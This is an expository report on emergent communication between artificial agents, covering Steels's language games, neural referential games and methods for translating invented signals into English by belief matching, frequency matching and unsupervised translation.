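An agent plays the discrimination game alone. It receives readings between 0 and 1 for each object on several sensory channels, and it has to find a description that fits one object, the topic, but none of the others in view. Suppose the topic has a brightness of 0.8 and a width of 0.3, and the only other object has a brightness of 0.2 and the same width. A new agent has no categories, so it fails. It then splits a channel in half. If it splits brightness, "upper half of brightness" will describe the topic next time. If it splits width, it will fail again and try another channel.

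Once every channel has a split, the agent divides one of the halves further. When several descriptions work, it chooses the one with the fewest parts, then the one with the coarsest categories, then the one it has used most. In one run with ten objects and five channels, an agent could tell all the objects apart after 150 games. Two agents with the same objects usually developed different categories, because many sets of splits work.

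In the naming game, a speaker and a hearer each have a list of words with scores. The speaker chooses a topic and sends its highest-scoring word for that topic. If it has no word, it may invent one. In the basic version, the speaker can also point. A hearer that doesn't know the word can add it to its list. After a success, both agents raise the score of the word they used and lower the scores of competing words. After a misunderstanding, they lower the scores of the associations that caused it. A word that more agents prefer succeeds more often, so its scores rise and it eventually replaces the competing words.

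Steels ran this game with 20 agents and 20 objects. The table shows the most common word for each of three objects and the share of agents that preferred it.

| Games played | Object 5 | Object 15 | Object 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | gabi, 20% | beke, 50% | de, 10% |
| 1,000 | gabi, 70% | beke, 70% | bopo, 20% |
| about 4,000 | gabi, 100% | beke, 100% | ki, 95% |

The finished vocabulary survived when a new agent replaced an old one every 100 games, because newcomers learned the existing words. It did not survive replacements every 10 games, because newcomers invented words faster than the population could settle on them.

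Steels joined the two games by attaching words to categories instead of directly to objects. An agent prefers categories that it has named successfully, so success in conversation affects which categories survive. The agents' categories therefore become more similar, even though no agent can inspect another's.

### The Talking Heads experiment

Steels wanted to know whether this would work on a large scale with real cameras. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes his attempt, which he intended as the first large-scale, open-ended experiment of its kind. The agents used movable cameras to look at geometric figures on a white board and played guessing games about them. The experiment ran at a public exhibition in Antwerp from 27 June to 3 October 1999. A second series ran in Cambridge and London from 22 January to 26 March 2000, with further installations in Paris and elsewhere.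 People could also log in over the internet and teach the agents words, so the agents may not have invented every word in the public runs.

An earlier run with two camera heads shows that agents can communicate successfully without meaning the same thing by a word. They first succeeded after 47 games, with the word "ki". Both agents used "ki" for a combination of categories that included a shape's area and how much of its bounding box it filled, but the speaker also included visibility and the hearer light intensity. Both descriptions happened to pick out the same shape, so neither agent had a reason to change. Steels acknowledges that sharing is always incomplete. A translation is harder to check when agents can coordinate without shared meaning.

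Steels chose his agents' sensory channels and let the agents form categories only by dividing those channels. Every category was therefore a range of a quantity he had chosen, such as area or brightness, so the categories were relatively easy to interpret. Neural networks can base their signals on much less obvious properties.

### Agents that communicate about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) re-examined a referential game in which earlier researchers had found preliminary signs of words for natural categories. The speaker and listener each see two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, drawn from 463 kinds, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols. In one version, both agents see the same two photographs. In the other, they see different photographs of the same two kinds, which should discourage them from relying on incidental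 details.

After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the agents on inputs made of random numbers, which depict nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents trained on different photographs did slightly better when shown noise than on the task they had practised. If they had learned a word for "beaver", they should have done badly on noise.

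Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in each agent's network, and measured the correlation between the speaker's similarities and the listener's. In the version where both agents saw the same photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between the two agents but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. Two photographs of avocados, for instance, had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's network. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone was 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the speaker's network.

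The input came from a vision network already trained to sort photographs into human categories. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that communication games usually rely on fixed networks of this kind. The agents therefore started with a good deal of human classification, though they discarded much of it.

When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. They conclude that the symbols describe how the target differs from the other input, not what the target is.

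A small invented code for the four-object world shows why this is enough. Suppose fruit is the brightest object, followed by water, thorn bushes and rocks. An agent that sees two objects sends "ba" if the target is the brighter one and "du" if it is the darker one. The listener compares the same two objects and always picks the right one. Across all pairs, the speaker uses "ba" every time for fruit, two times in three for water, one time in three for thorn bushes and never for rocks. An observer who counted these uses might conclude that "ba" means "good to eat or drink". But the agents would also succeed with two grey squares, provided one was brighter.

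The reward depends only on whether the listener picks the target, so any code that separates the target from the alternatives earns the full reward, whatever its words describe. A researcher can tell from a high score that information reached the listener, but not which information. To find out, the researcher has to vary the objects and the alternatives separately and watch which signals change.

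### Common things with the longest names

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern that the linguist George Zipf described. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether two neural networks would develop the same pattern. One network, the speaker, received one of 1,000 abstract inputs and sent a string of up to 30 symbols. The other, the listener, had to identify the input from that string. The most common input came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

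Pairs that got more than 99% of the inputs right used very long messages, and they used the longest ones for the most frequent inputs. Chaabouni and colleagues compared these messages, written in an alphabet of 40 symbols, with several other codes. The averages below weight each input or word by its frequency.

| Code | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
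| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a length penalty | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a length penalty | 29.40 |

The cause was a mismatch between the two roles. Even before training, the listener's network responded more distinctly to long messages of this kind than to short ones, so long messages were easier to tell apart. A human speaker pays for length in time and effort, but the speaker network paid nothing. Chaabouni and colleagues then added a cost to the quantity that training minimises:

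total cost = listener's error + α × message length

With α set at 0.5, frequent inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages. But fewer training runs succeeded, and when α was too large, the networks never learned to communicate.

People deciphering an unknown language can use word length as a clue to frequency. With these networks, they would have mistaken rare signals for common ones, so anyone translating an emergent language by machine should first find out how much effort its signals take to send.

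### Two agents with two languages

*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) gives agents a practical problem to solve, whereas a referential game rewards communication for its own sake. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them chooses a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Either agent can play either role.

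The best agents chose correctly 97.4% of the time. Similar agents that could not communicate were correct 88.5% of the time, largely because some tools are useful for most fruits. A good score in this game is therefore weak evidence of communication, so Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared what an agent did after a real message with what it would have done after other messages. In 78% of games, each agent sent at least one message that substantially changed the other's behaviour.

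The messages also carried information about the objects. A separate program that read only the messages of the agent with the fruit identified the fruit 37% of the time, compared with about 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was.

But the two agents did not use the same code. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made an agent play against a copy of itself, its success fell to 67%, well below that of agents with no communication. Each agent had learned to send one code and interpret another, like two people who each speak their own language and understand the other's. A program trained to read the messages when one agent had the fruit did no better than the baseline when the roles were reversed. The agents had swapped roles throughout training, so swapping roles was not enough to produce a common language.

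As with Burgos and Polani's agents, learning to interpret one agent's signals may not help with its neighbour's. A translator also can't assume that an agent will understand its own signals if someone sends them back. Such mismatches are less likely in NoiseWorld, because relatives share inherited equations for sending and responding.

### Pressures that make these languages more like human ones

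These three results date from 2018 and 2019, and later researchers have concentrated on changing the conditions that produced them. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications and concluded that encouraging agents to communicate is not enough to give their language the properties of human language. It also found the field's many measures hard to compare.

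*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) argues that the usual experiments lack two constraints on human speakers: limited memory and the need to alternate between speaking and listening. The paper is mainly concerned with compositionality, which means building the meaning of a message from the meanings of its parts. For example, agents describing four shapes in four colours could use 16 unrelated words, or combine four words for shapes with four for colours. A person would find the second system easier to remember, but a large neural network can memorise all 16 words, and even a different set for each partner, so it gains little from combining words.

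Galke and colleagues propose giving networks too little capacity to memorise every message from every partner, and having each agent use some of the same weights for speaking and listening. These were only suggestions at the time, although earlier studies had found that learning a compositional system takes less capacity than memorising a set of examples.

The evidence that new learners affect the language is stronger. When researchers repeatedly reset some agents, so they had to relearn the language, it became more compositional, because compositional languages are easier to learn. Larger groups of people also tend to develop more regular languages. Adding more neural agents did not have this effect on its own, but it did when the agents also learned at different speeds.

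Toquebiau and colleagues combined several of these conditions. Their agents swapped roles, used the same weights in both, imitated the words they received and met many partners. They developed shared words for colours, faces and everyday scenes with no human language to copy, and the method worked in large populations. The more widely a population shared its words, the easier its language was to learn. The agents in the fruit-and-tools game also swapped roles, but trained only in pairs and got no reward for using words the way their partners did. But for most of the pictures, Toquebiau and colleagues' agents relied on a vision network pretrained on other images.

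Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) studied the form of agents' messages in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*. They restricted agents to a small set of symbols, so the agents had to build words from meaningless parts, as human languages build words from sounds. Constraints modelled on those of speech encouraged the agents to string meaningful units together. The agents also tended to express several grammatical properties with one unit, as English does with the "-s" in "she walks". *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) adjusts the game's settings to produce languages that would be useful for training systems that later learn human ones.

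*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a recent line of work that replaces the simple agents in referential games with large language models. Their codes may well resemble human language, but these models had already learned human concepts from text.

A simulated world could apply many of these pressures to evolved agents without giving them a human vocabulary. Signals could use energy, networks could be small, and young agents could learn from older ones. But the code with "ba" and "du" would satisfy all these pressures, since it is short, easy to learn and usable by every agent in both roles. It would work less well if the listener saw more objects, because "brighter" cannot pick out the middle one of three. If all four objects were always present, each would need its own signal. Even then, the same signal would fit both "fruit" and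 "the brightest thing here" until the agents met a brighter object that was not fruit.

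## Translating a signal by the belief it produces

Nobody speaks both English and a language that simulated agents have invented, so a translator has no bilingual texts to learn from. A translator could instead pair the agents' signals with the phrases people most often use in the same situations, but Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) object in *Translating Neuralese* that two speakers in the same situation may choose to say different things. When two cars approach a crossing, for example, one driver might report exact coordinates while another says only "in the intersection". Slides by Andreas and colleagues show that pairing by situation could match "not sure" with "yes" if two speakers react differently to the same difficult formula.

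"Translating Neuralese" proposes that a signal and a phrase are translations of each other if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

### From a signal to a belief

Suppose an agent in the four-object world sends a certain signal 90% of the time when it sees fruit or water, and 10% of the time when it sees a thorn bush or a rock. All four objects are equally common. A listener who receives the signal and knows these rates can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each object, and these four probabilities are the belief that the signal produces. The probability of fruit is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.45. Water also has a probability of 0.45, and the thorn bush and the rock have 0.05 each.

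In general, the belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

Here z is the signal, x_a is the speaker's situation and x_b is what the listener can observe. The sum covers every situation x′ the speaker might be in. The same formula works for an English phrase, using the rate at which people say it in each situation. It also works when the signal is a list of numbers.

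The listener's observations matter because many signals mean little without them. In the invented code where "ba" marks the brighter of two objects, suppose the listener sees fruit and water. Hearing "ba" makes the listener certain that the target is the fruit, but hearing "good to eat or drink" would leave both objects equally likely. "The brighter one" produces the same belief as "ba" in every pair. A translator that compares beliefs across many pairs can therefore tell the right translation from the wrong one, while an observer who only counted the uses of "ba" might not be able to.

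### Measuring the difference between two beliefs

Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P is the belief the signal produces, and Q is the belief the phrase produces. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The table compares the signal with three phrases, using invented beliefs for each.

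| Signal or phrase | Fruit | Water | Thorn bush | Rock | Divergence from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's signal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| "water" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "plant" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| "fruit or water" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

For "water", only fruit and water contribute, because the other two probabilities are the same in both beliefs:

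0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.85) = 0.99 − 0.29 = 0.70

For "plant", the contributions come from water and thorn bushes:

0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45) = 0.99 − 0.11 = 0.88

The translation rule is to choose the phrase with the smallest divergence, averaged over the situations in which both the signal and the phrase are likely to occur:

translation of z = the phrase z′ that minimises the average of KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))

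If the only phrases available are "water" and "plant", the rule selects "water", even though "water" is true only 45% of the time that the agent sends the signal and "plant" is true 50% of the time. Someone who hears "plant" gives a thorn bush almost a 50% chance, even though the signal makes thorn bushes unlikely. Hearing "water" makes them too sure of water, but water is at least one of the two likely objects. "Fruit" would do exactly as well as "water" if people who heard it gave fruit a probability of 0.85. "Fruit or water" is a perfect translation, but the rule can select it only if it is on the list of phrases.

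The divergence depends on the order in which the two beliefs are compared. It is 0.43 nats from "water" to the signal and 0.70 nats in the other direction. A phrase that ruled out fruit completely would have an infinite divergence from the signal, however well it fitted otherwise.

Most worlds have too many situations to sum over them all, so Andreas and colleagues draw situations at random, along with alternative situations that the speaker might have been in as far as the listener could tell. They also train small networks to predict how often agents send each signal and how often people use each phrase, because the recordings cover only some possible situations.

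### How much reward a translation can lose

Andreas and colleagues chose to match signals by the beliefs they produce because they wanted people to form true beliefs about agents. Two agents that communicate through such a translator might do worse at their task than two that share a language. Matching signals by the actions they cause could prevent this, but the translator would sometimes have to give false descriptions. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary game in which a speaker sees one of three shapes and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The speaker has a name for each shape, but the listener's language only has words for "few sides" and "many sides". To make the listener pull the right lever for a hexagon, the translator would have to say, falsely, that it has few sides. The researchers leave aside whether a signal is better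 read as a description or a command.

They also proved that matching beliefs limits the loss. The proof covers a simple game with one message and one action, where rewards range from 0 to 1 and the listener takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the average divergence is at most D, then

reward with translation ≥ reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The first step uses Pinsker's inequality. If two beliefs have a divergence of D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). The expected reward of any action therefore differs by at most the same amount. A listener with the translated belief might overrate a bad action and underrate the best one by up to √(D/2) each, so it can lose at most √(2D) in expected reward.

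The limit is useful only when the beliefs are very close. The divergence must be 0.005 or less to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. At a divergence of 0.5, the limit reaches 1, which is the largest possible loss. "Water" has a divergence of 0.70, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

A poor translation may do no harm in one task but lower the listener's payoff in another. With the payoffs from the original four-object example, a listener should approach the object whether it hears the original signal, "water" or "plant", so neither translation lowers its payoff. In a second task, the listener has to bring a container. A cup earns 1 if the object is water and 0 otherwise, while a bucket earns 0.8 for either fruit or water. A listener who understands the signal brings the bucket and earns 0.72 on average. One who hears "water" expects the cup to earn 0.85, so it brings the cup and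 earns only 0.45 on average. Translating the signal as "fruit or water" doesn't lower the payoff in either task, or in any other that meets the theorem's conditions.

### Tests with colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that had learned to communicate by sending each other lists of 64 numbers. Two of the tasks were referential games, in which the speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. The researchers took the human language from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. The possible translations for the birds were only the 50 most common two-word phrases.

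In the third task, two cars had to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid without colliding, and neither driver could see the other car. Online workers played 382 games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages of one to three words.

To test a translation, the researchers gave it to a listener, and the listener had to pick which of two situations the speaker had been in. In place of human listeners they used simulated ones, whose choices matched those of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how the same kind of listener did with messages in its own language.

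| Task and direction | Random translation | Most frequent pairing | Belief matching | No translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to person | 50 | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Colours, person to agent | 50 | 70 | 73 | 100 |
| Birds, agent to person | 50 | 57 | 75 | 77 |
| Birds, person to agent | 50 | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Driving, agent to person | 50 | 45 | 57 | 77 |
| Driving, person to agent | 50 | 45 | 61 | 85 |

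Belief matching did best in every row. The simulated person identified colours slightly better from translated signals than from human descriptions. Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents had found a better way to describe colours than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it.

The results for driving are much weaker. Driving is the closest of the three tasks to the life of an evolved agent, because it takes many steps and the agents have more to communicate than which of two objects is the target. The researchers replayed recorded human games and gave an agent translations of the human driver's messages. Its average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the most frequent pairing and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents that shared a language. Belief matching and frequent pairing both had a completion rate of 67%, and random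 translations did almost as well at 64%.

Belief matching doesn't require most people to communicate as the agents do. Suppose the agents report their positions relative to a landmark, and only a few human drivers do the same. Translating by the most frequent pairing would probably produce whatever the majority say. Belief matching would find the phrases those few drivers use, as long as the majority use different ones.

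### Later attempts to link signals to words and pictures

Researchers have still not extensively studied how to interpret invented signals, according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026). Some have followed Andreas and colleagues in starting from the situations in which agents send a signal. In *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020), Unger and Bruni trained a sender that could see a whole grid to guide a receiver that could see only two cells. For each common message, they plotted where the target object tended to be when the sender used it. The plot shows the belief the message would give an ideal listener, and a person can look at it without choosing a phrase to translate the message.

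When the sender could send a message at every step, the plots were easy to interpret. The receiver always turned right after the most common message and always moved forward after the next two most common, which suited the object's likely position. When the sender could send only one message per game, the receiver responded to the most common one by walking until it met a wall, turning left and continuing round the edge. Unger and Bruni report difficulty interpreting messages in all but the simplest environments.

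Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) developed a program in *Concept-Best-Matching* that finds the best overall match between the words agents invent and a list of human concepts. It produces a dictionary and a score for how well the two vocabularies fit. But each invented word can match at most one concept, so a signal for "fruit or water" could be matched with only one of the two unless the list included the combination.

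A picture can express a belief that has no name. In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) trained a speaker to describe photographs to a listener using eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256. They then trained an image generator to redraw each photograph from the speaker's message alone. If a message tracks a visual feature that has no English noun, the generator can still learn to draw it.

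They tested the generator on 5,000 new photographs and measured how similar each drawing was to its original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.25 for drawings made from the agents' messages, 0.44 for human captions and 0.02 for random symbols. The speaker also saw the photographs through DINOv2, the network used to measure similarity, which could inflate the score for the agents' messages. But two other networks gave the same order.

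Omoto and Taniguchi also compared the pictures with English translations of the messages. Each trial used one or the other to identify which of two photographs looked more like the one the message described. When human captions gave some help in telling the two apart, accuracy was 74% with the translation and 71% with the picture. When the captions gave almost no help, accuracy fell to 55% with the translation, close to chance, and 63% with the picture. The messages therefore contained some visual information that the English translations lost.

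The generator can draw several pictures from one message, and the differences between them roughly show what the message leaves open. For the signal in the four-object world, about half the pictures should show fruit and half water. But an image generator also adds plausible details. Even random symbols rarely produced a completely broken image, and Omoto and Taniguchi can't yet say whether the messages mainly preserve objects, layout or texture. A person would also have to look through many pictures to work out what they had in common.

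Other researchers link signals to human words while the agents are still learning:

- Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, align agents' messages with a numerical map of human language. Li and colleagues report that the resulting signals also worked with unfamiliar teammates and in new situations.
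- Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, compress messages into a small set of symbols and align these with human concepts, using examples that a language model generates.
- Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work in the opposite direction. They collected messages from language models doing cooperative tasks, then trained simpler agents to use compressed versions of such messages. The agents could interpret messages with wording they had not met before.

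These agents received human concepts during training, unlike the agents this report is about. The results suggest that a shared task can connect signals to words, but they don't show that anyone could translate a code that evolved without words.

### When two agents share only a reward

Belief matching requires a record of the speaker's situation. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong without a shared view of the world. In it, a sender sees the state of one room and sends a signal to a receiver in another room, who chooses an action. Exactly one action earns a reward in each state. The sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the state, so they share only the signal and the reward. The researchers intend this as an extreme version of communication between people and artificial agents that perceive the world very differently.

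Every population learned to earn the full reward, but some pairs did so while interpreting the signals differently, much as two of Steels's agents succeeded with "ki". For example, a signal could stand for the first state when Alice sends it to Bob and for the second when Bob sends it to Alice, and both would still respond correctly every time. This caused a problem only when new partners arrived, because agents that relied on such misunderstandings could not learn to coordinate with them.

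Populations of three or more agents that could all interact with one another always developed shared interpretations. A third agent would receive the same signal from both Alice and Bob, so it could not respond correctly to both if they meant different things. A person working with a single evolved agent has no third agent to expose a misunderstanding. It would help to compare the agent's signals with the situations it was in, as Andreas and colleagues do, instead of relying on joint success.

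### What the method would need from an evolved agent

The method needs a list of the situations a signal could be about. A complete description of the Beach world would include the position and condition of tens of thousands of agents, so the designers would have to choose a few features, such as an agent's thirst and its distance from water. They might leave out one that matters. If an agent signals only when it is thirsty and near water, and the list doesn't include thirst, the method will translate the signal as "water".

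The method also needs examples of agents and people communicating in the same kinds of situation. The agents' messages are easy to collect in a simulation. To collect human messages, designers could have people control a simulated robot, as in the driving game, and record what they say to a partner. In NoiseWorld, designers could show a player their coordinates and ask them to guide another player to that position. A language model could supply phrases more cheaply, but they would depend on how the designers described each situation.

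Agents that send no signals, such as those in the Beach world, present a further problem. Andreas and colleagues suggest treating many networks as if one part were sending messages to another. A researcher could then compute the belief that an internal state would give an ideal observer and look for a phrase that produces the same belief.

That belief, like the information a probe finds, may include more than the agent uses. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor the networks in their paper generally work out these probabilities explicitly, though both can behave as if they did. If an evolved agent just turns north when a number is high, and the number is also higher near rocks, the translation might mention rocks even though no agent responds to them.

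The method is least reliable for concepts that have no short human phrase. It always returns the best phrase on its list, even when that phrase is a poor match, so designers should check the divergence as well as the translation. They could leave a signal untranslated when its divergence is above a set limit. They could also add combinations of phrases, but the list would grow quickly, since 50 words already make 1,225 pairs joined by "or". *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) builds on the belief-based approach to look for messages whose meanings combine in a regular way, which could remove the need to list every combination. Even so, a category such as "good place to have behind me" might need a phrase too long to use.

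Translation is even harder for situations that no person has been in. Nobody has had to leave a child in the cell behind them or sense the world through eleven numbers, so there are no records of what people say in those situations. The network that predicts human phrases would still extrapolate an answer from other situations, and no one could tell from the divergence that the human half of the comparison was a guess. Designers could turn an unfamiliar sensor reading into a colour or a sound and let people play the agent's part, but the players would need time to get used to the new sense before they could talk about it consistently.

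## Translating by matching the structure of two systems

Belief matching requires paired records of agents and people communicating in the same situations, but several other methods do not. They use the relations inside each system, such as how often its signals occur and which ones occur together, to search for the mapping that makes the two sets of relations agree.

### Matching by frequency

Suppose a population of agents uses three signals. "Mo" makes up 50% of everything they send, "ta" 30% and "lu" 20%. People who describe a similar world use "water", "food" and "danger" in the same proportions. Only one of the six ways to match the signals to the words gives every signal a word of the same frequency, and it matches "mo" to "water", "ta" to "food" and "lu" to "danger".

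Now suppose the frequencies are 40%, 40% and 20% on both sides. "Lu" must still mean "danger", but "mo" could mean either "water" or "food". Recording more signals won't help, because the two frequencies are equal. We can only tell which matching is right by using further structure. If "mo" follows "lu" nine times in ten, and people who have just mentioned danger mention water next nine times in ten, then "mo" probably means "water".

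Sometimes there is no further structure to use. If the northern half of a world mirrors the southern half, the signals for north and south could have the same frequencies and the same neighbours, so a translator couldn't tell them apart from the signals alone.

The method also assumes that the agents and people mention the same things equally often. If the agents signal mostly about danger and people talk mostly about water, matching by frequency produces a tidy but incorrect dictionary.

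### Translating an emergent language without paired examples

Unsupervised machine translation applies the same idea to whole sentences. Researchers developed it for human languages with few or no translated texts. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues used it on signals that neural networks had invented in referential games. They believe they were the first to translate an emergent language without paired examples.

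In their games, a speaker sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64. The listener has to pick out the photograph from ten. The researchers created four versions by changing the other nine photographs. If the target shows a giraffe, the alternatives are:

- Random: any photographs in the collection, such as one of a fire hydrant.
- Inter-category: photographs from nine different categories other than the target's, though the scenes may overlap. A cycling scene and a tennis scene can both contain a person, for example.
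- Supercategory: photographs from the same broad group, such as one of a cow.
- Category: other photographs of giraffes.

Levy and colleagues recorded the messages from each game and trained a translator in three steps. They began with a language model trained on a large amount of English text. They then trained it further on the agents' messages, so that one network represented both languages. Finally, the network translated sentences into the other language and back, and training reduced the difference between the result and the original. They also trained it to repair sentences whose words had been shuffled, dropped or blanked out.

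A successful round trip does not prove that the translation is right. A translator could turn every message about giraffes into a sentence about buses, and every sentence about buses back into a message about giraffes, and the round trip would still succeed. Like matching by frequency, the method depends on the two bodies of text having similar patterns. Here the English text consisted of captions for the same photographs as the messages, though the translator was never shown which caption belonged with which message.

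The researchers scored each translation against the photograph's five human captions and kept the best score. Their main measure, BLEU, rates how many runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, to measure how well each translation fitted the photograph.

| Game | Correct choices from ten photographs | Share of symbols in use | BLEU | CLIP score |
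|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 68% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | 78% | 66% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | 77% | 73% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | 71% | 56% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the translations were much closer to the untrained agents' level than to the human one. As a check on the method, Levy and colleagues also translated Chinese captions into English without paired examples, and got a BLEU score of 5.65. That makes the agents' languages look about as translatable as Chinese, but the Chinese collection was only about a quarter the size of the English one. The Chinese translations could also be badly wrong, and one caption about two zebras came out as a herd of elephants. Neither comparison shows how well a fluent caption for the wrong photograph would score.

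Levy and colleagues conclude that semantic diversity, meaning variety in what the agents have to tell apart, makes a language easier to translate. The inter-category game had the best scores, and the researchers suggest that its agents had to communicate what kind of thing the target was, which is also what captions mostly describe. The supercategory game, where the alternatives were similar, had the worst scores. But the random game's language was harder to translate than the category game's, even though the random game had varied alternatives and every photograph in the category game showed the same kind of thing. The BLEU scores come from only three languages per game.

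The agents in the category game used the fewest symbols, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on simple features such as camera angle, background and object size. The translator still produced ordinary captions. If they are right, a translation like "a giraffe in a field" could describe the photograph correctly and still be a wrong translation of the message.

Each run of a game also seems to produce its own language. Which photographs were easy to translate differed from run to run, even in the same version of the game. People would probably need a new translator for each population.

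The agents' signals and the English captions were about the same collection of photographs, which people had taken of everyday human scenes. The speaker and listener also shared a vision network already trained to sort photographs into human categories. An agent from an invented world would have neither advantage. To use the method on such an agent's signals, its designers would first need a large body of English about its world. They could generate this from the simulator's log, but the log also records what each agent sensed when it signalled, so they would have paired examples and could use belief matching instead.

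### A theory of translation without common subject matter

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether translation is possible when the two sides talk about different subjects and their grammars have no known similarity. People, for example, talk about smartphones, which whales do not, and they rarely talk about echolocation.

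The theory defines a correct translation as the one that an imagined mermaid, fluent in both languages, would give. Where English has no suitable word, she might report "something about echolocation". The theory assumes that her way of translating is among a known set of candidate translators, and that she never gives two different messages the same translation. It also assumes a prior, ρ, which gives the probability of any English text as a translation. The prior must give every correct translation a nonzero probability.

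A language model could supply the prior, because it has learned which statements are plausible as well as which are grammatical. One model made a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times as likely as a calf nursing from its father. The best candidate translator is the one that makes all the translations together as plausible as possible:

chosen translator = the f that minimises Σ log₂ [1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))]

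Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the recorded messages. If the prior uses only how often people use each word, this formula gives the same result as matching by frequency. With frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, the correct matching gives an average of 1.49 bits per signal, while swapping "water" and "food" gives 1.63. With frequencies of 40%, 40% and 20%, both matchings give 1.52.

Longer texts give more chances to catch a translation mistake. Suppose a translator always writes "ocean basin" where it should write "reef". A sentence about returning from the ocean basin is plausible, but a later one about the many sea turtles there is not. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the text with this mistake was about 1,000 times less likely than the correct one.

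### How much data the theory requires

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for two simplified models of language. In one of them, each sentence states a fact that links two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". They illustrate it with a puzzle in Welsh:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
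| | herring eat mysidacea |

Each Welsh sentence may not mean the same thing as the English sentence beside it. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so those two should match. "Eog" is the other animal word that occurs with "siarc", as "salmon" does with "sharks", so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "bennog" as "herring". The reader can solve the puzzle without any translated sentence because the same animals eat one another in both sets of sentences.

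With at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant multiple of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The agents' language has words for r things, and English has words for n. There are m recorded sentences and an average of d facts about each thing. The parameter α measures how much the two sides agree on the facts, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

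More recordings reduce only the second part, and halving it takes four times as many sentences. The first part remains no matter how many sentences are recorded, because some things may occupy matching positions in the web of facts. If two animals ate the same prey and had the same predators, for instance, nothing would distinguish their names. Halving α makes the first part four times as large, and a language would need four times as many facts about each thing to compensate.

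The other model assumes nothing about grammar. Both sides simply avoid some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Here α is the share of possible texts that are nonsense on both sides, and it can be at most one half. With probability 1 − δ,

error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

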